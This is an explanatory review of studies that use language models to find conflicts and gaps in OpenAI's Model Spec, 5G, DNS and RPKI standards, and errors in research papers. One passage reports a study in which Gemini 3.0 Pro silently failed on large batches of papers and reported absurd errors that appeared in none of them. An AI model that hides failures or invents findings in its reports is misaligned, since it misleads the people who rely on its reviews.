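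Without the second step, the model would have to compare 81,810 pairs of rules, most of them unrelated. Sorting by topic also brings together rules from distant parts of the document. The two rules in the broken-code example come from different sections and have different topics, so they would probably have been in separate groups if the program had not merged small ones.

The researchers ran the third step five times on every group, which made 160 requests. The model returned 17 reports, which left 13 candidates after duplicates were merged. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost more but produced similar findings, so the results probably don't depend on one company's model.

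### The five confirmed conflicts

Two reviewers examined each candidate independently and discussed any disagreement until they reached a verdict. They confirmed the broken-code conflict and four others:

| Subject and level | Situation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Legal omissions, system | A local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission | The model must obey local law, but must also tell users about legally required omissions |
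| Fiction, user | A user requests a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal | The model must call such violations of human rights wrong, but must not impose an objective view on creative work |
| Output-only tasks, user | A developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | The model must translate without comment, but must also point out false premises |
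| Reassurance, user | A parent describes putting a child at risk, then asks to hear that she is not a bad mother | The model may be polite to protect a user's self-image, but must not flatter |

The translation case is fairly convincing, since the model cannot both stay silent about the error and point it out. The August 2026 release clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and that change may have helped create the conflict.

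The reassurance case is weaker. The researchers' definition requires that no behaviour satisfy both rules. The two rules disagree about what is allowed, but the first only permits politeness, so a model can obey both by withholding the reassurance. OpenAI's article also describes guidance on this tension, under which the model should follow norms of politeness but stop short of white lies that amount to sycophancy and harm the user's interests. If the reassurance case counts as a false alarm, VeriSpec's precision falls from 38.5% to 31%.

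Whether the two rules conflict in the fiction case depends on what counts as a question. In the October 2025 version, they are neighbouring items in a list of approaches for different contexts. The first covers questions about human rights violations and gives "Should slavery be legal?" as an example. The second covers roleplay and creative work. A reader could decide that a request for a monologue falls only under the second item, in which case the rules would not conflict.

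The legal conflict may also be resolvable. The same version qualifies the duty to obey the law with the words "consistent with our Red-line principles". In one of those principles, OpenAI commits to further transparency in its own products when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws. That gives some support for putting disclosure first, though it contains no instruction for the model to break a law.

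The findings are still useful despite these objections. If careful readers can defend two incompatible responses to the same request, the wording needs attention even if it isn't strictly contradictory. Xie and colleagues sent all five cases to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. That response is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the developers consider every case a defect, and Xie and colleagues report no resulting change to the text.

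The paper does not describe the eight rejected candidates individually, but it reports that every candidate at the root and guideline levels failed. The default to inaction may explain some of the root-level failures, and context overrides guidelines so easily that two of them are rarely binding at once.

### Comparison with simpler prompts

The researchers compared VeriSpec with five simpler baselines. All used Claude Opus 5 and had five attempts. In the table, "Evidence" means the situation and arguments that VeriSpec requires for each report.

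| Method | What the model received | Reported | Confirmed | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectAgent | The whole Spec, with a coding agent's tools | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| DirectPrompt | The whole Spec in one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| SectionText | The text of one section at a time, with a demand for evidence | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| SectionGroup | The rules from one section at a time, with a demand for evidence | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
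| PlainDetect | VeriSpec's groups, without the demand for evidence | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | Its own groups, with a demand for evidence | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The first two rows matter most to anyone planning to paste a specification into a chatbot and ask for contradictions. A capable model given the entire document produced 25 reports, and none held up when checked. Researchers working on 5G standards have also compared a structured method with an unstructured prompt.

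The failures followed a common pattern in which the model flagged tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception. One report described the permission to transform a user's material as contradicting the bans on certain content, although the permission explicitly covers output that the Spec would otherwise restrict. The model had access to the whole text but evidently did not always use the relevant part.

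PlainDetect had access to the relevant context but still reported 221 conflicts. Exceptions, worked examples or the ranking of rules resolved most of the false ones, and in others a single response could satisfy both rules. VeriSpec's requirement for evidence cut the number of reports to 13. The requirement did more than filter PlainDetect's output, since VeriSpec had five confirmed findings and PlainDetect had three, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

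Running VeriSpec cost $11.12 per confirmed finding, and running PlainDetect cost $15.82. The methods differ much more in the review time they require, which these figures exclude. A reviewer has to read about 74 PlainDetect reports for every real conflict, compared with fewer than three from VeriSpec. At 15 minutes per report, one person would need 55 hours to check PlainDetect's list and a little over three hours to check VeriSpec's.

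Grouping the rules by section found only the legal conflict, whose two rules are in the same section. Xie and colleagues explain that this method misses conflicts between distant rules. That fits the broken-code conflict but perhaps not the fiction conflict, whose rules were next to each other in the October 2025 version. If they were still next to each other in August 2026, the model's input included both rules and it failed to report the conflict.

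### What remains uncertain

The precision figure depends on the researchers' own judgement of their program's reports. Using two independent reviewers helps, but the researchers do not say how often the two disagreed or whether they knew which method had produced a report. The sample is also small. Five successes in 13 give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 64%, which does not account for possible errors in individual verdicts.

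VeriSpec's recall is unknown, as is usual with natural errors, but the grouping step limits it because the model compares only rules in the same group. Only pairs of rules at the same level can count as inconsistent, and the 405 rules form 27,589 such pairs. The 32 groups, with at most 26 rules each, contain at most 10,400 pairs. The model therefore skipped at least 62% of the same-level pairs. Most of those are surely unrelated, but the model would miss a conflict between rules that the topics failed to group together. The definition of inconsistency also covers only pairs, so it excludes sets of three rules that are compatible two at a time but not all together.

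Repeating the search offers limited reassurance. Xie and colleagues report that the number of distinct candidates levelled off at the fifth attempt, but there was no sixth attempt to confirm this. Further attempts with the same model and groups would also tend to miss what earlier attempts missed.

The study covers one release of the Model Spec. A search costs about $56, so OpenAI could afford to repeat it after every update. Xie and colleagues expect VeriSpec to work on other rulebooks for AI behaviour, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, but have not tested this. The Model Spec is a convenient starting point because it labels its sections by authority and marks its sample responses as compliant or not. In a specification without those labels, a reviewer would first have to work out which statements take precedence.

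## Mobile-network and Internet standards

Two rules in the Model Spec conflict when both apply to the same request. Technical standards can also have the opposite problem, where no rule covers a message that arrives. Dang and colleagues searched 5G mobile network standards for such gaps using SpecLens, a program they presented in September 2026. SpecLens guides a language model with a scaffold, a fixed procedure that divides up the work and defines what counts as a finding.

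3GPP writes the standards for the radio network that phones connect to, and the O-RAN Alliance writes the standards for a version that operators can assemble from different vendors' equipment. An O-RAN base station has a central unit and one or more distributed units. If engineers at two vendors interpret the standard differently, their units may not work together.

### How a valid message can meet no rule

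A 5G standard defines message syntax in tables and a formal notation called ASN.1, which specify the fields in each message, the values they can take, and which fields are optional. Software can check a message against these definitions. The standard uses ordinary English to define the procedures a device must follow when it receives a message. The right action often depends on the device's state, such as which connections are open and which replies it is waiting for.

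The syntax allows a vast number of field combinations, and each can arrive while the device is in any of many states. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so some valid messages reach a device in a state for which there is no rule.

Dang and colleagues treat each device as a state machine, which moves from one state to another when it receives a message. For a state *s* and a message *m*, let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of next states that the specification allows. If the set has exactly one member, the case is fully specified. An empty set is a gap, and a set with two or more members is a fork. The standard's writers have to repair a gap by adding a rule, and a fork by either tightening the wording or giving the devices a way to agree on one option.

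The main example is a message called UE Context Release Request, where "UE" stands for user equipment, usually a phone. A distributed unit sends the message to ask the central unit to release a phone's connection, and the central unit may then start the release. Under a clause on abnormal conditions, the central unit ignores any candidate cells listed in the message that belong to a different connection.

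Suppose the request names a connection that the central unit doesn't have, perhaps because the unit has already released it. The message is valid and the situation can occur, but no sentence in the procedure covers it. Δ(*s*, *m*) is empty, so this is a gap. One engineer might program the central unit to discard the request, while another might have it return an error, and both products would conform to the standard. Two open-source implementations, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, differ in a similar way on a related message, a command to release an unknown phone's connection. Both ignore the command, but only srsRAN reports an error.

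Dang and colleagues distinguish gaps and forks from contradictions. Every sentence in the release procedure may be correct, and no two of them conflict.

It is harder to tell a fork from deliberate flexibility. The central unit "may" start the release, so the text allows at least two next states, one with the connection released and one with it still open. This meets the formal definition of a fork, although the standard's writers probably meant to leave the choice open. Counting next states cannot reveal intent, so SpecLens leaves that judgement to people.

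### How SpecLens searches

SpecLens examines one procedure at a time. It collects the text, the message tables and the clauses they refer to, and then asks a language model about four things:

- **Trigger:** whether a rule applies to this message in this state.
- **Effect:** what new state, reply or clean-up follows.
- **Ordering:** which of two overlapping events comes first.
- **Eventuality:** whether a wait or a series of retries must ever end.

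The model checks ordering only if events can overlap, and eventuality only if the procedure can get stuck. For every finding, it must cite the relevant messages and sections and describe a sequence of events that leads to the problem. VeriSpec similarly required a concrete situation for each reported conflict.

The model then labels the finding as a gap or a fork and writes out two to four behaviours that the text permits. An ordinary program, rather than the model, assesses the finding's importance by comparing these behaviours. It checks whether one device would accept a message that another rejects, then whether the devices would end up in different states, and finally whether they would send different replies. If nobody could observe a difference, the program drops the finding.

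SpecLens repeats the search without showing the model its earlier findings, because examples tend to make a model look for the same kinds of problem again. It stops when at least 80% of the findings in two consecutive runs are duplicates. On average, this took three to five runs per procedure.

### Expert review and tests on real code

The researchers applied SpecLens to 36 procedures from six protocols, using three inexpensive models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They audited the 197 findings from GPT-5.4 mini. For 40 of these, they read the source code of OpenAirInterface and srsRAN and found that the two programs handle the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the text of the standards. Both accepted 145, both rejected two, and they disagreed on ten.

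According to the paper's abstract, experts accepted 185 of 197 findings (94%), but that total combines the 145 that both experts accepted with the 40 from the code review. Precision is high either way. Of the 145, 105 are forks and 40 are gaps. Ninety-five of the 145 concern the effect of a message, so the standards bodies could fix most of them by stating what the device does after it accepts the message.

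In a separate test, the researchers ran code from both implementations on findings from all three models. The two implementations behaved differently in 60 cases. In 32 they took conflicting actions, such as accepting and rejecting the same message. In another 16 they ended up in different internal states, and in 12 they sent different notifications. For example, when a message lists two data flows under the same identifier, OpenAirInterface applies the first description and srsRAN the last, and both report success. When a distributed unit gets no answer to its setup request, OpenAirInterface waits indefinitely, while srsRAN gives up after three seconds.

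These differences matter to anyone who combines the two programs, but not all of them prove that the standard is at fault, because one of the programs may be unfinished. In one of the 60 cases, for example, srsRAN's code for the feature is only a placeholder.

Dang and colleagues do not report recall, because nobody has a complete list of the gaps and forks in these standards. The limited overlap between the three models suggests that each misses many of them. Depending on how strictly the researchers matched the findings, all three models found only 5% to 17% of the gaps identified, and at least two found 28% to 54%. Only one model found each of the rest. A clean report from a single model would therefore be weak evidence that a standard has no gaps or forks, though running all three is cheap, at 8 to 38 cents per finding.

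### What happened without the scaffold

The researchers also gave the same three models the same text with a plain instruction to list every underspecification. This produced 551 findings, compared with 525 from SpecLens, but 269 of them repeated a type of complaint the model had already made about the same place, typically that behaviour is undefined when an optional field is absent. SpecLens produced 155 such repeats. Problems that span several steps made up 58% of SpecLens's findings and 42% of those from the plain prompt.

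More capable models did not close the second gap. In a smaller test with three sizes of GPT-5.4, about 30% of the largest model's findings spanned several steps with the plain prompt. With SpecLens, 50% to 60% of even the smallest model's findings did. The difference is partly by design, since SpecLens includes specific questions about ordering and eventuality and the plain prompt doesn't.

A harder test for the scaffold used two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each received a whole specification and the plain prompt, and could write scripts, call tools and organise the work as it liked. Together they produced 530 findings, which the researchers sorted by their main characteristic:

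| Type of finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine gap or fork | 244 | 46% |
| Optional item mistaken for a gap | 96 | 18% |
| Choice deliberately left to operators or vendors | 89 | 17% |
| Message that the syntax does not allow | 38 | 7% |
| Case covered in another document | 30 | 6% |
| Editorial or reference error | 27 | 5% |
| Duplicate | 6 | 1% |

Fewer than half of the findings held up. In 185 findings, about a third of the total, the AI reviewer treated as a defect something the specification deliberately left open. One report called the rules for prioritizing some data flows over others underspecified, even though it quoted the clause that leaves the matter to the operator. The share of genuine findings varied by protocol, from 62 of 97 to 20 of 86.

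The gap between 46% and SpecLens's 94% probably overstates the benefit of the scaffold, because the unscaffolded findings had to pass a stricter test. The experts accepted a SpecLens finding if no relevant statement in the standard settled the case. For the 530 unscaffolded findings, the researchers also asked whether the case had been left open on purpose.

To see what the stronger models missed, the researchers took 36 SpecLens findings from four procedures and looked for them in the models' output. Claude Opus 5 fully reproduced 14, partly reproduced 13 and missed nine. GPT-5.6 Sol fully reproduced 12, all of which Opus also fully reproduced, and missed seven. According to the paper's introduction, a third of the scaffolded findings were missed, but the detailed figures are 25% for Opus and 19% for Sol, and only five findings were missed by both models. For most of the others, at least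 one model had noticed the right feature but not the exact step where the rule was missing.

This comparison also uses SpecLens's findings as the answer key, so it doesn't show how many of the 244 genuine findings SpecLens had missed. Some of the 244 were probably new, given how little the three cheaper models overlapped.

### Is a missing rule harder to find than a conflict?

Dang and colleagues attribute the poor results of open-ended prompts to what the model is asked to find. A reader can point to the passages that contradict each other, but can see that a rule is missing only by considering a particular message in a particular state. They argue that a model asked to list omissions repeats the most obvious kind and readily lists omissions whether or not they exist.

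Records of errors found by people are consistent with this explanation. Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments), and readers can report errors in them. *RFCScope* (Pawagi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) classified 273 technical errors that reviewers had verified over 11 years. Of these, 202 were inconsistencies and only 37 were cases of missing or incomplete information. Inconsistencies may be more common, or people may notice and report them more often.

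Of the inconsistencies, 119 were direct. For example, RFC 7598 allowed a length of up to 128, but the standard it refers to sets a maximum of 96. Another 70 required some inference. One section of RFC 7233, which covers requests for part of a file, implied that a request fails only if it starts at a position greater than the file's length. But another section numbers the bytes from zero, so a 500-byte file ends at byte 499, and a request starting at byte 500 must also fail.

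Pawagi and colleagues then used language models to search 20 recent RFCs for both kinds of problem. One model call reported problems, another checked the reasoning, and two of the researchers reviewed what was left. They found 31 new problems in 14 of the RFCs. The RFCs' authors have confirmed eight, and three of those have led to official corrections.

Planted errors allow a more direct comparison. In *RFC2TLA+*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 14 RFCs in two ways. In one version they deleted sentences about a server's replies, so that the protocol could get stuck. In the other they added a route around a required step, such as logging in. Their program uses GPT-5.1 to turn the text into a state machine and conditions that must always hold. A model checker, which is a conventional tool, then searches the possible states for a dead end or a broken condition.

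The program detected the missing replies in 33 of 42 runs and the bypasses in 36 of 42, an overall recall of 82%. The three-run difference could easily be chance. The program also reported errors in six of 42 runs on unaltered RFCs. Some of these reports pointed to real vagueness, such as an incomplete account of what a file-transfer client should do if the server closes the data connection early.

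The difficulty of spotting an absence can't fully explain the poor results without a scaffold, because the models that searched the whole Model Spec for conflicts made much the same mistake of reporting problems that the document had already resolved. Dang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mainly contributes a standard for what counts as a finding.

### A contradiction among the DNS findings

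The researchers also tried SpecLens on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. DNS is much older than 5G, and its engineers have had decades to clear up ambiguities. The researchers replaced less than 10% of the existing workflow, examined a handful of procedures and compared the behaviour of up to five server programs.

One gap concerns ordinary queries with the class value NONE. The RFCs define a meaning for this value only in updates, but it is also syntactically valid in queries. Two servers refused the query, one reported a format error, another replied that the operation was not implemented, and the fifth returned an address.

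One fork concerns the serial number of a zone, which is the set of records that a server manages. The number must increase after an update, but the RFCs do not specify by how much. After one update with three changes, two servers increased the number by one and another increased it by three. The difference rarely matters because other servers that copy the zone check only whether the number is higher, but it can affect a program that predicts the next serial number and relies on it in a later update.

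The third case is an internal inconsistency in RFC 2136. Every DNS record has a lifetime, which limits how long other computers may keep a copy. Suppose a record has a lifetime of 300 seconds, and an update adds the same record with a lifetime of 60. Under one part of the RFC, the server ignores duplicates, and two records can be duplicates even if their lifetimes differ, so the lifetime should stay at 300. Under another part, the server replaces the old record with the new one, which changes the lifetime to 60. Of the four servers that Dang and colleagues describe, two kept 300 and two changed it to 60. Operators often shorten the lifetime before they move a service to a new address, so on the servers that kept 300, the move would take effect later than they expect.

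Dang and colleagues classify this case as a fork but acknowledge that it comes from a contradiction. An engineer who obeys one clause violates the other, whereas either choice in the serial-number case complies with the standard. Servers disagree in both cases, so somebody has to read the text to distinguish a fork from a contradiction, because testing running servers cannot separate them.

Checking a flagged problem also requires reading the related documents. SpecLens also flagged an update that adds and deletes the same record, but a rule that changes are processed in order already determines the result. The researchers removed such cases by checking the whole family of DNS standards.

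### Leaving the judgement to people

In *The Fault in Our Drafts* (May 2026), Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues gave a language model a much smaller role. They studied RPKI, a system of certificates that helps networks check who is entitled to announce a block of Internet addresses. About 50 RFCs define it.

The researchers started from problems in working software instead of the text of the standards. They generated about 20 million test objects and compared how three programs validated them. They also collected problems from public bug reports, earlier research and a survey of live servers. They then traced the problems back to the RFCs by hand and identified 12 flaws in the standards, eight of them new.

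A difference between two programs doesn't prove that the standard is flawed. The tests revealed 61 differences between the programs. The researchers traced 23 of them to flaws in the RFCs, and in the other 38 a program had failed to follow a clear rule. The proportion may well be different for SpecLens, which looks for a flaw in the text before it tests any code.

Some of the 12 flaws are conflicts. RFC 6487 forbids certificates from containing extensions it doesn't mention, but it also permits software to ignore certain unrecognised extensions. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a direct contradiction. A more charitable reader could apply the first rule to whoever issues a certificate and the second to whoever checks it, but the RFC doesn't explain how the two rules relate.

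Other flaws come from vague terms. The same RFC restricts which "fields" a certificate may have without defining the word. The developers of one program concluded that an organisation's name was not allowed, so their software treated more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks as unprotected. Amazon's certificates no longer cause this problem, but the standard's wording has not changed.

The researchers finished this analysis before they built a tool that uses a language model, GPT-4o, to help with future reviews. When a user enters a term, a conventional search finds every section that contains it, and the model picks out the definitions. When a user describes a requirement, the model goes through all the sections and extracts the relevant passages. People then decide whether the passages conflict. In one trial, the model collected ten passages about how reliably RPKI services must be available,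 including those the researchers had already analysed by hand.

Jacobsen and colleagues limited the model to retrieval because, they write, recent work had found language models unreliable for reasoning about complex tasks such as finding flaws in RFCs. They cite a general survey from 2025 and did not test whether a model could find the 12 flaws itself. Their caution was reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what current models can't do, especially since GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. A model limited to retrieval can also still give false reassurance. If it leaves out one of two conflicting passages, the expert may see nothing wrong with the other.

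### Errors that outlive their corrections

An RFC never changes after publication. The RFC Editor publishes corrections in a separate list, *RFC Errata*, so the original text stays online with its errors, and other websites copy it.

RFC 3390, published in 2002, raised the limit on the initial window, which is the amount of data a computer may send at the start of a connection before it receives any acknowledgement. The RFC described the increase as optional, with the words "MAY start with a larger initial window". "Larger" should have been "smaller", because the sentence was meant to let computers send less than the new limit, but as printed it lets them send more. A careful reader could notice the mistake from the context, since making an increase optional means allowing a smaller value. The correction came in 2016, more than 13 years later.

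RFC 1534, from 1993, lists the option that identifies a type of network message as number 51 instead of 53. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a reader needs another source to catch the error, such as the table of options in RFC 2132, where the RFC Editor lists the code as 53. Comparing RFC 1534 with RFC 2939, published in 2000, would give false reassurance because, according to the RFC Editor, the later document contains the same mistake. A reader, Tyler Tidman, reported both errors in September 2001, and the RFC Editor now lists the correction to RFC 1534 as verified.

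RFC 1534 and RFC 3390 are both among the examples in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, an October 2026 study that found 60 of 2,321 verified errata still in circulation. The study searched about 148 million web pages from FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, for copies of the erroneous passages crawled more than a month after the error was reported. The copies came from 20 websites, and 38 of the 60 errors were technical. The search found the corrected wording for only two of the 60.

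The sample is only about 1/150 of the English part of FineWeb, so the full dataset probably contains more such pages. But the count depends heavily on how the study dates a correction. If the study includes only pages collected after the last update to the official record, the count falls from 60 to two, mostly because a 2019 migration updated many old records.

The study suggests that an AI reviewer might accept erroneous wording it has learned because the wording is familiar. However, it didn't test any model on reviewing an RFC, and it doesn't show that a model has learned these particular errors. Instead, five models answered 59 questions about corrected passages from European Union law without access to the documents. When they committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. In a separate comparison, a model trained on legal texts showed no sign of preferring the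 errors more than its base model did, so the wrong answers can't be traced to the datasets in the study.

Ding and colleagues worried that memory could also make a model miss faults, because it might recognise a famous protocol and recall the correct behaviour instead of noticing the error in the text. They removed names and RFC numbers to make recognition harder, and also tested their program on three invented protocols. The program detected 16 of the 18 faults planted in the invented protocols (89%), compared with 82% in the real RFCs. The difference is consistent with their concern, but the sample is small and the invented documents were mostly much shorter. Memory can sometimes help, since a model that remembers the number 53 could use it to catch the 51 in RFC 1534.

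The tests on EU law suggest that an AI reviewer should be less likely to rely on outdated wording in an RFC if it also receives the errata. The researcher showed the models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version only 53% of the time, little better than chance. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time. Providing errata helps only with errors that somebody has already reported.

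## Errors in research papers

Like specifications, research papers contain definitions, formulas, numbers, and claims that have to agree with them. Most of the available measurements of AI reviewers come from papers because they are easier to experiment on than specifications. The leading AI conferences receive tens of thousands of papers a year, authors often publish the editable source files, and some conferences publish the reviews. Researchers can plant errors in these papers, collect mistakes that human reviewers noticed, or look up the ones that authors later corrected.

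The results on research papers carry over to specifications best when they concern errors in formulas, numbers and definitions. Many other faults in papers concern experiments, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and most specifications contain no experiments.

### FLAWS: planted errors in 2025

FLAWS, the test that limits a model to ten excerpts, dates from November 2025. It consists of 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error. Xi and colleagues took the papers from ICML 2025, a leading AI conference, so each had already passed peer review. They built the pairs in five steps:

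1. A language model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds but the text still reads coherently.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards changes that announce themselves as errors, merely repeat a known limitation, or look too easy.
4. Another copy searches the altered paper, and the researchers drop every error it finds.
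5. The researchers turn the altered source files into PDFs and choose one error per paper at random.

In a sample of 118 planted errors, human judges considered 110 valid.

A model under test receives the PDF and returns its excerpts with the most serious first. It scores a hit if any excerpt matches any passage that the planted error affects. One way to decide this is to count words. If *d* is the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn excerpt *x* into passage *y*, their similarity is

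S = 1 − d / max(|x|, |y|),

where |x| and |y| are the lengths in words. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match, so two 20-word passages match if they differ by fewer than ten words. A language model also compares the passages, and its approval is enough on its own. This scoring agreed with human judges in 246 of 253 cases.

| Model | Hit with first excerpt | Hit within 3 | Hit within 10 | Average excerpts returned |
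|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

The 39.1% is the recall of a model asked for a ranked list of up to ten errors, in papers that all contained an error, with no penalty for wrong excerpts. About half of GPT 5's hits came from its fourth excerpt or later, so a reviewer that was free to report nothing and listed only the errors it was confident of would lose some of those hits. The test also included no unaltered papers, so it didn't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on a sound one. A model earned a hit by quoting the right passage, even if it misunderstood the error.

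GPT 5 leads partly because it reported more excerpts. All five models returned between 19 and 25 excerpts for every planted error they found, so they differed more in how many excerpts they returned than in how often those excerpts contained a planted error. Not all the other excerpts were false alarms, because accepted papers also contain mistakes that weren't planted.

GPT 5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had planted itself, even though the fourth step had filtered out every error that a copy of GPT 5 found. The final scoring was more lenient than the filter's, which may explain some of these hits. The rest suggest that a model can miss errors in one search and find them in another.

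### How 2026 models do on planted errors

The models tested in FLAWS are more than a year old, and newer ones score higher on similar tests. The errors differ from test to test, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including mathematics, econometrics and genomics. Its scoring is stricter than that of FLAWS in one respect, because a comment must explain the error correctly as well as quote the passage. Given a single prompt asking for all the issues in a paper, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 54.3%.

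Recall rose to 71.6% for GPT-5.5 and 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 when the models ran inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab. The program splits a paper into passages and has the model check each in turn against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper's notation, definitions, key equations, assumptions and claims. With the summary, the model can detect, for example, that a symbol on page 20 no longer has the meaning it had on page 3.

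The gains were uneven, as the results for GPT-5.5 show:

| Planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |

(For faulty reasoning, the paper's introduction gives a rise from 36.8% to 68.4%, which does not match the figures in its results. It may refer to a different model or set of papers.)

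The last row matters most for specifications. It covers flipped signs, wrong subscripts, altered numbers and miscalculations, and GPT-5.5 missed more than half of them with or without the scaffold. Some of these errors may not have been fair tests, because Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged seven invalid or ambiguous, mostly altered numbers and empirical claims. Recall on valid errors of this kind is probably somewhat higher than 47.3%, but unlikely to approach the 85.2% for flawed experiments.

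Litvak tested 2026 models on his 100 errors in psychology papers. The results again show that systems which report more tend to catch more:

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
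| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 at high effort made about 51 comments per paper, seven of them about planted errors. Nobody checked whether the remaining comments were correct.

Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published the favourable one, but no system pointed out the omission. Models had similar difficulty with gaps in network standards, where nothing on the page looks wrong.

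*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, October 2026) describes a preprint on clinical trial reports, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, with much higher figures. Fifteen models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors on average, while human reviewers found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. To reduce the chance that the models had memorised the answers, the researchers added trials published in 2026 to an older set that 607 people had reviewed.

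The errors belonged to 14 recurring types, so a model that knows what a trial report should contain can look for each in turn. No such checklist would include a contradiction between two particular formulas. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, also judged the reviews, though they worked from a fixed answer key. The 99% result is good evidence that current models can find standard faults in method, but it doesn't contradict the much lower figures for altered formulas.

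### Second opinions and large batches

Different models miss different errors. When Litvak pooled the reports of all his systems, recall rose from 71% to 93%. Nguyen and colleagues got 83.3% from six models together, compared with 71.6% from the best single model. Running the same model again helped less. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors, although GPT 5's second attempt in FLAWS did find more.

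A proof can pass several AI reviews and still contain an error that breaks it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture for the mathematician Q. Tang, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify, a separate checking system that also uses language models, then caught a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another that broke the proof. Those three reviews came from one company's products, so they may have been prone to missing the same errors and deserved less weight than three independent reviews.

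Pooling the issues from repeated runs also adds up the false alarms. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simple calculation in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. If a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, a person who runs it ten times has to read about 100 issues to find one critical error.

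A model can miss most errors when it is given too many papers at once. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on academic papers with planted typographical damage, reversed statements and absurd phrases. The model found 50% of the planted errors when it received one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. It didn't disclose that it had failed to process the large batches, and it reported absurdities, such as a "telepathic squirrel", that appeared in none of the papers. A company with hundreds of related specifications would be unwise to submit them all in one prompt.

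### Mismatches that human reviewers noticed

Errors that a language model plants may not resemble those that authors make. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real mismatches that human reviewers pointed out between a paper's text, figures, tables and equations. In one, a figure and the text define the same reward function differently.

The researchers collected 18,009 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference that publishes its reviews. They used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied, since authors who reply usually fix the inconsistencies reviewers point out. A language model picked out 6,056 possible mentions of an inconsistency, and people confirmed 384, in 353 papers. Reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency in 17.0% of the ICLR 2025 submissions the researchers analyzed. The true share is higher if reviewers missed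 inconsistencies in the other papers.

Selch and colleagues turned the mismatches into multiple-choice questions. In the main task, a model sees part or all of a paper and has to choose the inconsistency from four descriptions. Other tasks ask for the right repair or for the figure or table that conflicts with a given one. Random guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested 21 models, whose average scores ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%. The table gives the results of four on the main task, and their averages over all tasks:

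| Model | Conflicting parts only | Whole page | Whole paper | Average, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% | 52.8% |
| GLM 4.5V 106B | 51.8% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 25.0% | 26.6% | 27.8% |

The better models did worse as they received more of the paper, even though they still had the same evidence. But to show the models the whole paper, the researchers fit all its pages into five images, so smaller text may explain some of the decline.

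The multiple-choice format inflates these scores. If a model guesses at random whenever it does not recognise a mismatch, a score of 46.9% means that it recognised about 29% of the mismatches. The question also reveals that an inconsistency exists, which a reviewer of a new document does not know.

The wording of the options can also give away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, apparently by using clues such as the options' length and phrasing. The researchers therefore rewrote the options as short structured records, and the model's score without the paper fell to 34.0%. The scores in the table come from this version.

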